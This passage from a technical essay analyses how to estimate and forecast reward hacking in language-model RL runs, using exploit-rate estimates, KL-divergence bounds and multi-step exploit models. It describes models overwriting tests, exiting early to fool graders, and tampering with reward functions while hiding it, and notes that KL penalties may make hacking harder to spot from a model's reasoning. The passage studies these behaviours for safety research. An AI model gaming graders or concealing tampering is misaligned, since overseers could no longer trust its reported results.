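The estimates did better on four exploit types that the subject model learned late. At checkpoint 25, the estimate for these types was 0.081% and the direct rate was 0.099%, but the direct rate is based on only about four exploits in 64 attempts at each of 62 problems. At checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimates were 0.0074% and 0.0000090%, and direct sampling found no exploits. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with any rate up to about 0.08%, so it is too imprecise to show whether either estimate was right.

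### Early exploits did not look deliberate

Reasoning interpolation assumes that a model plans an exploit before writing it. But the reasoning contained no exploit-related words for three of the four exploits at checkpoint 6, 35 of 56 at checkpoint 15, and only 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44. The 35 at checkpoint 15 looked accidental.

The hints in the problems may partly explain this. EleutherAI had disguised them as specifications, logs or error messages, so a model that followed what looked like a specification could trigger the flaw without planning to.

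An estimate built from openings about cheating measures the probability of an exploit that begins with thoughts of cheating, which is lower than the probability of the exploit overall. The difference matters for RL because an outcome reward is the same whether or not the model meant to fool the grader, so training can also reinforce exploits the model finds by accident.

But accidents explain only a small part of the error. At checkpoint 15, 37.5% of the exploits contained an exploit-related word, and those alone put the rate at about 0.17%, more than 30,000 times the estimate. Timing probably explains much of the rest, because a proposal that starts with the plan to exploit misses rollouts that start with an honest attempt and turn to cheating later. The donor often mentioned the exploit within its first four words. In the subject model's own exploits, the first exploit-related word typically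 came 74% of the way through the reasoning at checkpoint 15 and 41% of the way through at checkpoint 44.

### Can the trend predict which exploits will emerge?

An estimate that is far from the true exploit rate could still rise when the true rate is about to rise. EleutherAI tested this on 16 cases, each pairing one exploit type with one model. In six cases, the exploit rate eventually passed 10%. For each case, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope as a prediction.

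It evaluated the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the exploit emerged gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Prediction based on | AUC by checkpoint 5 or 6 | AUC by checkpoint 12 or 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning interpolation | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Openings from an unrelated fine-tuned model | 0.63 | 0.82 |
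| Openings from a prompted model | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Log-probability of example exploits | 0.50 | 0.45 |

With six positive and ten negative cases, there are 60 pairs to rank, and an AUC of 0.90 means ranking 54 of them correctly. But eight of the negative cases came from a control model trained on ordinary coding and mathematics data, which never learned to exploit. So in 48 of the 60 pairs, the task was to distinguish a model trained on exploits from one that was not. Only two negative cases came from the exploit-trained model, which EleutherAI says is too few to draw a confident conclusion.

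The experiment also used SFT on exploits instead of RL, because SFT was cheaper and produced a more predictable rise. In a real RL run, the same training data would have to produce both hacking and honest outcomes. The donor needs examples of the exploit types in advance, so the method would have to generalize to detect a loophole nobody had thought of. EleutherAI's results table also omits the obvious comparison, which is the trend in directly sampled exploit rates. That rate had already risen from 0.03% at checkpoint 1 to 0.45% at checkpoint 15.

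### Why the log-probability of one example fails

The check that takes the least compute is to calculate how likely the model is to write the exact text of a known exploit, which requires no sampling. In EleutherAI's comparison, this check had an AUC of 0.50 and then 0.45, no better than chance.

As with the fake test function earlier, the main problem is that the check scores one string instead of summing over all strings that work. Length alone makes the score tiny. A 200-token program whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, as does an honest program with the same length and token probabilities. The score can also fall while the exploit becomes more common, if the model shifts to different variable names or a different version of the exploit.

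EleutherAI also placed each example directly after the prompt, even though GPT-OSS-20b normally reasons first. The relevant probability would also have to be summed over all the reasoning that could lead to the exploit.

The same problem arose in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* with dangerous chemical instructions. Most of its experiments computed the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. The paper notes that this misses sentences with the same content in a different order. Counting correct answers more generally required repeated sampling, with 100 to 500 outputs per prompt.

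The probability of one working string is still a valid lower bound on the exploit's probability, but a proposal model can supply a better one. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes a "propensity bound", a lower bound calculated with a separate proposal model and used as a reward when training an AI system to search for rare behaviors. Lower bounds of this kind can be very loose. If the deliberate cheater in the earlier example kept only its exploits, the average logarithm of their weights would give a valid lower bound of about 0.001%, while the true rate is 0.1%. A lower bound can therefore show that an exploit is within reach of training, but it can't show that the exploit is out of reach.

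### Proposals built by steering the model

Importance sampling has worked better for harmful answers to direct requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built their proposals by activation steering. They computed the difference between a model's average internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of it to the activations as the model wrote. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they could blend the steered and original models' token probabilities or switch to the original model after a certain number of tokens. They chose the settings automatically on a tenth of the test queries.

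Across 313 harmful queries and five models, the estimates generally matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The team reports estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, where direct sampling would usually find nothing.

This probably worked where reasoning interpolation did not partly because a safety-trained model mostly just has to not refuse in order to give a harmful answer, and steering makes that more likely for many different harmful answers at once, whereas code exploits can arise in many unrelated ways. The models also did not produce separate reasoning, so there was less text in which the proposal and the original could diverge.

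The comparison only covers probabilities that 10,000 direct samples could detect, because it excluded queries with no hits. It cannot confirm much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one query to the model Phi-4. Paraphrasing that query raised the estimate to 0.15%. A different paraphrase of the same query raised the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B from exactly zero to 14%. Even an accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the probability for similar prompts. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm.

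*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) also starts from a less safe version of the model, but extrapolates instead of reweighting. It blends the two models' raw token scores in different proportions, measures how often the model complies with harmful requests at the blends where compliance is common, and extends the trend to the original model. The estimate depends on the trend continuing where no one has observed the behavior, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

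### Which mistakes matter most?

Wu and Hilton (2024) formalized low-probability estimation for language models using a simpler event than a reward hack. They asked how often a model that always chooses its most likely token outputs one particular token on random inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators on this problem using small transformers with one to four layers. The true probabilities, between one in a billion and one in 100,000, came from running about 4.3 billion random inputs.

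The estimators failed in different ways:

- **Importance sampling over inputs** searches for inputs that trigger the token. For the rarest tokens it often found none, and its estimate was exactly zero.
- **Quadratic logit decomposition** splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, turning n samples into n² artificial ones. It treats the parts as independent, which they need not be, and it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.
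- **Multilevel splitting** breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of samples pass each of five successive thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Parulekar and Liu's version searches through the model's activations. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered.

Some common ways of scoring these estimates fail when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu introduced a score that stays finite and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. With about equal penalties, multilevel splitting scored best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, quadratic logit decomposition scored best because it tended to overestimate.

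A developer deciding whether to start an RL run is closer to the second situation, because a false alarm leads to some extra investigation and a missed exploit can spoil the run. However, a method that tends to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound, and these methods would need considerable adaptation to handle an event as complex as a working exploit.

Methods that approach a rare event gradually also need a way to measure how close they are to it. Dorman and colleagues studied how often an 8-million-parameter story model writes text that is very hard to read. Their sampler repeatedly cuts a story, rewrites the rest, and accepts or rejects the change in a way that favors unusual readability scores. Readability varies by degree. Because a grader usually just passes or fails a program, a developer looking for exploits would have to find some other quantity that rises gradually as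 the program gets closer to fooling the grader.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Extreme-value forecasting instead estimates how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce the behavior. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* first estimates how often each prompt in a small set produces the behavior. It then fits a straight line to the ten prompts with the highest probabilities, relating the logarithm of their surprisal to the logarithm of the number of prompts. Under this model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the worst prompt's surprisal by the same factor.

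Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a surprisal of 10 nats (a probability of 0.005%), and the worst of 1,000 has 7 nats (0.09%). The forecast is then 4.9 nats (0.7%) for the worst of 10,000 and about 3.4 nats (3%) for the worst of 100,000.

In tests, samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts were used to forecast the worst case among as many as 90,000. The forecasts for specific harmful outputs were within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the sampled prompts. Each forecast relies on ten of the sampled prompts, so an unusual sample can make it inaccurate.

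For RL, this forecast could help when some prompts in a pilot set have a measurable exploit rate and the full training set is much larger. If no prompt in the pilot set produces the exploit, the developer first needs another way to estimate those probabilities. The forecast also assumes that the pilot and training prompts come from the same distribution and that the model stays fixed, but RL changes the model. Deng and colleagues found that the same starting policy can begin hacking at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate.

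## What does KL divergence show, and what does it miss?

Unlike an exploit's starting probability, which describes one behavior before training, KL divergence measures how far training has moved the whole policy, including changes unrelated to the exploit. It requires no list of exploits and no detector, and many RL runs already log it. But a given value is hard to interpret as evidence about reward hacking.

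For a prompt x, the KL divergence of the trained policy π from the starting policy π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. To estimate it, sample responses from the trained policy, compute each response's log-probability under both models, and average the differences. The average over all prompts gives one number for the run. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, offer an intuitive reading: KL is the average amount of evidence an observer would gain, from watching the trained policy act, that it was the trained policy and not the original one.

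A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so the KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at each token. Training logs that show the average per token can make a large change look tiny. A shift of 6.3 nats over a 500-token response appears as 0.013 nats per token.

The order of the two policies also matters. KL(π‖π₀) averages over what the trained policy writes, so it rises sharply if the trained policy often writes something the starting policy almost never writes. KL(π₀‖π) averages over what the starting policy writes, so an exploit that the starting policy rarely writes gets little weight in the average.

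### The least KL an exploit needs

Suppose training raises the exploit rate from p to q. Sort all responses into exploits and everything else. An exploit's probability under the trained policy is q times its share of all that policy's exploits, and its probability under the starting policy is p times its share there. Its log-ratio is therefore ln(q/p) plus the log-ratio of the two shares. The same reasoning applies to the other responses, with 1 − q and 1 − p. Averaging over everything splits the total KL into three parts:

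- **Exploit rate:** q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).
- **Form of the exploits:** q times the KL between the two policies' distributions over exploits.
- **Other responses:** (1 − q) times the KL between their distributions over everything else.

KL divergence is never negative, so the total is at least as large as the exploit-rate part. This also holds when p and q are averages over many prompts.

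In the overwrite-tests experiment, the share of responses that hacked or tried to hack rose from 0.09% to about 93%. The minimum KL for that change is

0.93 × ln(0.93/0.0009) + 0.07 × ln(0.07/0.9991) = 6.45 − 0.19, or about 6.3 nats.

The estimate of the starting rate was imprecise. Its 95% interval ran from 0.002%, which would give a minimum KL divergence of 9.8 nats, to 0.5%, which would give 4.7. If the exploit had started at one in a billion, the minimum would have risen from 6.3 to 19 nats. With the policies in the opposite order, it would have risen only from 2.65 to 2.66 nats, so that order is nearly useless for distinguishing a rare exploit from an extremely rare one.

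Given the total KL and the exploit rate either before or after training, we can also use the formula to bound the other rate. If the exploit rate started at 0.09%, the rate after training cannot exceed about 22% with a total KL of 1 nat, or 3.6% with 0.1 nats. If the rate after training is 93% and the total KL is 12 nats, the starting rate must have been at least two in a million. This lower bound is useful when sampling the starting policy found no exploits, but it can be calculated only after the run.

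### Comparison with best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Because it changes no weights, it is a convenient benchmark for how much selection a given exploit rate requires. If the grader accepts only exploits, best-of-n returns an exploit whenever at least one of the n samples contains one. Raising the exploit rate from 0.09% to 93% therefore requires 1 − (1 − 0.0009)ⁿ = 0.93, or about 2,950 samples.

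Many papers have calculated the KL of best-of-n as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 7.0 nats for 2,950 samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula gives only an upper bound. In the paper's simplest counterexample, a model produces two outputs with equal probability and the reward prefers one of them. The true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

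A pass/fail grader creates the same situation. Best-of-n changes how often exploits appear but not their relative frequencies, so its true KL in this example is exactly the minimum of 6.3 nats. As the number of samples grows, the KL approaches a limit of 7.0 nats, the exploit's surprisal. The formula is nearly exact when every response has a tiny probability and a distinct score, as with long replies scored on a continuous scale.

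### What a KL penalty allows

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes average reward − β × KL. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form, which Beirami and colleagues also give:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ).

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If exploits earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the odds of an exploit rise by a factor of exp(1/β). The table shows the result for an exploit that starts at 0.09%.

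| Penalty strength β | Exploit rate at the optimum | KL at the optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.66% | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.5 |
| 0.104 | 93% | 6.3 |
| 0.05 | Over 99.99% | 7.0 |

A β of about 0.10 is weak enough to allow an exploit rate of 93%. The exploit rate reaches 50% when β is roughly the reward gap divided by the starting surprisal, which here is 1/7.0, or 0.14. At β = 0.02, even an exploit with a starting probability of 2 × 10⁻²² would make up half of the optimal policy's responses. No real run would sample such an exploit, but that is because the number of rollouts is limited, not because of the KL penalty.

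GRPO weakens the penalty further. It rescales rewards before applying the KL term, which widens the gap between success and failure under a pass/fail grader to about 2 or more. If one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, the gap is about 4. A β of 0.1 then restrains the exploit no more than a β of 0.025 would without rescaling.

The optimum is different when the model can also earn the reward honestly. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image-generating models, states that at the optimum the odds between two outputs equal their starting odds times exp(reward difference/β). If both outputs earn the same reward, their odds do not change. On a problem that the overwrite model solved 20% of the time, the optimal policy would still produce correct solutions about 220 times as often as overrides. Overrides took over anyway, so the optimum does not describe the outcome of those runs.

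### The 2022 experiments on reward models

Much of what researchers believe about KL and reward hacking comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper studies reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so the researchers replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score they called the "gold" reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized instruction-tuned GPT-3 models against a proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

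The gold reward first rose and then fell as KL increased. With d for the square root of the KL, two formulas fitted the curves:

- **Best-of-n:** gold reward = d(a − b·d)
- **RL:** gold reward = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy, and larger proxies hold up better under optimization. In an invented example where best-of-n has a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, and returns to its starting level at 16 nats. For best-of-n, the team chose the formula using data up to about 6 nats, then tested its predictions at about 10 nats, with 60,000 samples per prompt.

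RL used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect. The KL of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, whereas the KL of RL without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward instead. Gao and colleagues therefore warned against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting either reward, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL.

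They also found that a KL penalty acted like stopping training early. At a given KL, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

These experiments measured a gradual decline in quality under one type of grader. They did not study discrete exploits such as a fake test function, so the KL at which their gold reward peaked cannot serve as a safety limit for a coding run. The best-of-n KL values came from the formula that Beirami and colleagues later corrected, but the error is probably small for long, varied replies. More recent work has tested whether a high KL means hacking and a low KL means none, as the curves might suggest.

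### High KL without hacking

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the reward model so that RL would need no KL penalty. After ordinary training, they trained the reward model further against a best-of-n policy that kept selecting the responses it scored highest. The reward model learned to score that policy's responses low relative to a reference policy's, while still predicting the human preferences in its data. This removed the advantage of responses whose high scores the data didn't support.

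They then trained Pythia-1b, a small language model, to summarize posts. Another model judged how often its summaries beat human ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | KL from reference (nats) | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 9.2 | 40.2% |
| Ordinary | No | 192.6 | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 11.6 | 36.0% |
| Pessimistic | No | 114.0 | 40.8% |

With the pessimistic reward model, the policy moved 114 nats and kept its quality. The instruction-tuned model it started from had a win rate of 25.6%. Someone who saw only the KL would probably have expected something close to the collapse at 192.6 nats. The experiment shows that a large KL can be harmless, but the extra distance brought almost no benefit over the ordinary reward model with a penalty, and an AI judge may have blind spots of its own.

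He and colleagues reached a compatible result with image models. They applied the KL penalty only to images that the reward in use ranked much higher than two other reward models did, treating those rewards as the least trustworthy. Penalizing about 10% of the samples was enough to prevent hacking, which suggests that a penalty on every sample mostly restricts harmless changes. They also reset the reference model at intervals, as *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative variant of GRPO does.

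### Hacking despite a KL penalty

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, trained four models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. One loophole was to exit the program with a success code before any test could fail. The prompts described the loopholes in detail and asked the model not to use them. Two of the models were from the Olmo 3 family and two from GPT-OSS, and the team trained them at penalty strengths of 0, 0.005 and 0.02.

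All four models learned to hack at most of these penalty strengths. In one run, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack and later stopped. A further sweep with that model added a penalty of 0.1, and in that sweep weaker penalties led to faster and more consistent hacking. So the penalty had some effect, but it did not reliably prevent hacking at the strengths in the main sweep.

The formula for the optimum would predict this. The runs used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With a rescaled reward gap of 2, an exploit that starts at 0.09% can reach 50% at any β below about 0.29. The prompts also described the exploits, which may have made them more likely from the start and reduced the KL needed to make them common. The results are organized by penalty strength, not by the KL each run reached, so they are evidence against relying on a weak penalty but don't show that a run with a low measured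 KL can have a high exploit rate.

The KL penalty may also change how a model hacks. Two training runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one without the penalty and one with a penalty strength of 0.02, had similar exploit rates. But with the penalty, the model much more often reasoned about an honest solution and then submitted an exploit it hadn't mentioned. This could happen because the penalty adds up over tokens, so changing only the final program adds less KL divergence than changing the reasoning too. That explanation is speculative, and Golechha and colleagues stress that they did not repeat the comparison with more random seeds. If the pattern holds up, a penalty intended to limit hacking would make hacking harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning.

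In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that staying close to a reference model in one stage of training makes reward hacking worse in the next. They first trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. This method has its own β, and a higher value keeps the policy closer to the reference. They did this at three values of β, then trained each resulting model with RL against a group of small reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of hacking damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as β increased.

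The evidence for this claim is weak. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The penalty in the RL stage also grew with β, so the models differed in more than their starting point. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the damage to less varied responses after the first stage, but the three models had nearly identical entropy, a measure of this variety, at 0.81 to 0.82. In their appendix, they derive that entropy should rise with β, whereas their explanation requires it to fall. The gap between proxy and true performance was also negative for most of training, but the damage measure counts only the moments when it was positive.

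### How low KL can hide an exploit

KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed from its starting point, so an exploit that was already common adds little to it. If the starting policy cheats half the time, training can raise this to 100% while adding only 0.69 nats.

An exploit that remains rare also adds little to the KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that raising an output's probability from a very small value p to a somewhat larger value q adds about q ln(q/p). An exploit that rises from one in a million responses to 1% of responses has become 10,000 times more common, but the minimum KL is 0.08 nats. A harmless habit that goes from 50% to 70% of responses has the same minimum.

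Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can be useless if the grader's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the chance that the starting policy gets a reward above t is 1/t². A new policy could produce such rewards with probability 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to its average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting policy would be 0.08 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.00015 nats for t = 1,000,000. A policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero, without any improvement in its true performance. This is impossible with light-tailed rewards, because the gain in average reward shrinks to zero along with the KL.

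The result shows that such policies can exist, but training might not find them. The two open reward models that the team tested also looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found a string so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Pass/fail graders have a maximum reward, which rules out this failure. The failure may still be possible with an unbounded score, such as a measured speed-up that an exploit can inflate arbitrarily.

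Cohen and colleagues identify a different weakness, which arises in unfamiliar situations. They consider an idealized starting policy that imitates trusted people by Bayesian prediction. In a situation it has never seen, this imitator gives some probability to simple behaviors that the people would never choose, because it cannot rule them out, and RL can amplify these behaviors. They prove that after any simple, unprecedented event, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays within a limit set by the length of a short program. This limit does not depend on how safely the people behaved. More training data helps only very slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

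Language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran a practical check. They fine-tuned an agent with RL while penalizing its KL divergence from Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model. The agent did exploit the probability that Mixtral still assigns to simple behaviors. The researchers describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

They also show that a policy close to one reference can be far from another. Suppose people never take a certain action, a model trained to imitate them takes it 0.5% of the time, and RL leaves that rate unchanged. The RL policy's KL divergence from the imitation model is zero, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite.

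### Comparing visited states instead of actions

Small changes to an agent's actions can add up over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the starting policy, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. The difference between the policies was clear in their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states, or of states and actions together, that it visits over time.

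The team compared penalties on actions with penalties on occupancy in four simulated environments, using five random seeds for each setting. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, for two of the environments. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Blood sugar | Traffic control |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| RL with no penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| RL with a KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −1.33 |
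| RL with a KL penalty on states and actions visited | −48.9 | −1.25 |
| RL on the true reward | −43.4 | −0.93 |

The occupancy penalty made a large difference for blood sugar and a small one for traffic. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer could not choose this way without knowing the true reward. Occupancy is also harder to measure because it has no simple formula. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it by training an additional network to tell the two policies' states apart.

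Action-based KL can mislead partly because it is averaged per step. If the environment responds to both policies by the same rules, the KL of an entire rollout is the sum of the KLs of its actions, and the KL between the states the policies visit cannot exceed that total. An average of 0.01 nats per step looks negligible but adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps. Summing the KL over the rollout avoids this false reassurance, but it does not show whether the states reached are harmful.

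When a model writes a single response, that response is one action, so the two approaches are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations. For a coding agent, the relevant comparison might be how often each policy leaves the test files altered, regardless of the commands it used.

They also recommend replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm and then subtracts 1. This makes it far more sensitive to outputs that used to be rare. The exploit that rose from one in a million to 1% and the habit that rose from 50% to 70% each required 0.08 nats of KL, but their minimum chi-squared divergences are about 100 and 0.16. When the team trained a chatbot against a learned reward model, the chi-squared penalty gave a median true reward of 16.94, compared with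 16.81 for KL, 16.37 for the starting policy and 9.16 without a penalty. The difference in median reward between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between seeds under KL.

### Isolating the exploit's share

The three-part split of the total KL can also separate an exploit from everything else that training changed. The calculation needs the exploit rates before training (p) and after it (q), a set of labeled responses from the trained policy, and each response's log-probability under both models. It averages the log-ratios separately for exploits and other responses, subtracts ln(q/p) from the exploits' average and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) from the others' average, and weights the results by q and 1 − q, respectively.

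Suppose the exploit rate rose from 0.09% to 93%, and the average log-ratio is 20 nats for exploits and 10 nats for other responses. These two averages are invented. The total KL is 0.93 × 20 + 0.07 × 10, or 19.3 nats, which divides as follows:

| Source of the KL | Calculation | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit rate | 0.93 × 6.94 − 0.07 × 2.66 | 6.3 |
| Form of the exploits | 0.93 × (20 − 6.94) | 12.1 |
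| Other responses | 0.07 × (10 + 2.66) | 0.9 |

Only about a third of the total, 6.3 of 19.3 nats, reflects the exploit becoming more common. The largest part comes from how the trained model writes its exploits and which problems it uses them on. This part can grow for trivial reasons. If the starting policy had 50,000 equally likely wordings for the fake test function and the trained policy always uses one of them, that alone adds 10.8 nats to each exploit's log-ratio. The 6.3 nats, rather than the total, are therefore the relevant measure of how far the exploit was from the model's earlier behavior.

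The split depends on a good estimate of the starting rate, p. If direct sampling found no exploits, the upper limit on p still gives a minimum for the exploit-rate part. With no exploits in 10,000 samples and a rate of 50% after training, that part is at least 3.4 nats. Summing the log-ratios of only the tokens in the exploit code is not a substitute, because when a model reasons first, its reasoning may determine that the exploit will follow long before the code begins. The code can then be likely under both policies, and the KL comes from the reasoning tokens.

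A control run instead shows how much additional movement the loophole caused. Golechha and colleagues trained a control with the same RL setup but the loopholes disabled, and used it to compare rates of other misbehavior. The same comparison would work for KL, at the same training step and over several seeds. The difference in KL would include side effects of hacking, such as changes in the model's reasoning on problems where it does not hack. It could also be negative, because a model without a loophole has to keep learning to solve the problems, and that may move its policy further than learning a single trick that works on all of them.

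## How many coordinated steps does the exploit need, and does that make it distant?

Exploit rates and KL divergence measure an exploit as a single event, but many exploits have several parts. An agent might have to find the grader's files, notice a weakness, write code that uses it and submit that code in the right place. If any part is missing, the reward is zero. How far the exploit lies from the model's earlier behavior depends on how unlikely each part is, as well as on the number of parts.

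The chain rule of probability gives the exact relationship. If an exploit consists of steps 1 to m, then

P(exploit) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step m | all earlier steps),

where the vertical bar means "given". Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the exploit's surprisal is the total of its steps' surprisals. Here are two invented exploits with five steps each:

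| | Five unlikely steps | One unlikely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Step probabilities | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1%, 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% |
| Exploit probability | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.66% (about 1 in 150) |
| Surprisal | 11.5 nats | 5.0 nats |
| Expected count in 76,800 rollouts | 0.8 | 504 |

The one-decision exploit is about 650 times more common than the other exploit, even though it contains the rarest single step. That step comes first and accounts for 4.6 of the exploit's 5.0 nats, while each of the others adds only 0.1. An extra step barely changes an exploit's distance if the model takes it 90% of the time, but adds 2.3 nats if the model takes it 10% of the time.

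The number of unlikely steps also affects how quickly the probability can change. Suppose ordinary training doubles the probability of every step. A one-step exploit with a probability of 1 in 100,000 becomes twice as likely. An exploit with five 10% steps starts at the same probability but becomes 32 times as likely, or about 1 in 3,100. Halving each step's probability would instead make the five-step exploit 32 times rarer. The starting probability of a long exploit is therefore a less reliable guide to its probability later in the run.

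### Measuring each step in context

The formula uses the probability of each step at the point where the model would take it, which tests of isolated skills do not measure. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small language models to perform two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. Multiplying those accuracies would predict near-perfect results on problems that combine the operations, but none of the models solved any of 150 such problems in 64 attempts each. Similarly, a developer who confirms that a model can perform each part of an exploit has learned little about how often it will perform them together.

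Multiplying the steps' overall rates can also make an exploit look far too rare if the steps share a cause. Suppose 1% of a model's rollouts are attempts to cheat, and in those the model takes each of three steps independently 90% of the time. In other rollouts, it takes each step independently by accident 0.1% of the time. Each step then appears in about 1% of rollouts. Multiplying the three rates gives one in a million, but the probability of all three steps together is 0.73%, more than 7,000 times higher.

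For the same reason, a step can be rare overall but common among exploits. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) reports that a model sometimes rewrote its own reward function and, in some of those cases, also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. Suppose a model tampers with its reward in one of 1,000 rollouts and hides the tampering in a fifth of those. Hidden tampering then occurs in only 0.02% of all rollouts. Most of that rarity comes from the tampering, which contributes 6.9 nats, while the hiding adds only 1.6. A run that reinforces tampering will therefore soon sample plenty of hidden tampering too.

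Agents can also retry failed steps. If a step works 10% of the time, ten independent attempts give it a 65% chance of working at least once. With ten attempts at every step, the exploit with five unlikely steps would succeed in 12% of rollouts instead of 0.001%. But the agent can retry this way only if it can see whether each step worked. When the only feedback is the final reward, it has to get all five steps right without knowing which ones failed.

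A developer can locate the unlikely steps by giving the model part of the exploit. For correct solutions, Qu proposes a "handoff curve": supply the first few steps of a known solution, let the original model continue many times, and record how often it succeeds. Applied to the two invented exploits, the same procedure would give these success rates:

| Steps supplied | Five unlikely steps | One unlikely decision |
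|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.66% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 73% |
| 3 | 1% | 81% |
| 4 | 10% | 90% |

If the model has no other route to the exploit, dividing each success rate by the one below it gives the probability of the step in between. For the one-decision exploit, the success rate rises a hundredfold after the first step and then hardly changes. The method requires a known exploit, and the supplied steps should resemble what the model would have written itself. EleutherAI's estimates were wrong partly because they started from openings unlike most of the model's own exploits.

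### Counting decisions instead of tokens or tool calls

The number of improbable decisions is more informative than the number of steps. A decision is improbable if the starting policy would rarely choose what the exploit requires, for example with a probability below 10%. Any threshold is arbitrary, so the count should be reported with the total surprisal.

Tokens are a poor unit for counting steps because most of them follow almost automatically from earlier ones. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after RL on mathematics. Next-token probabilities were nearly unchanged at more than 98% of token positions in one RL version, and at 83% in a version trained with fewer restrictions.

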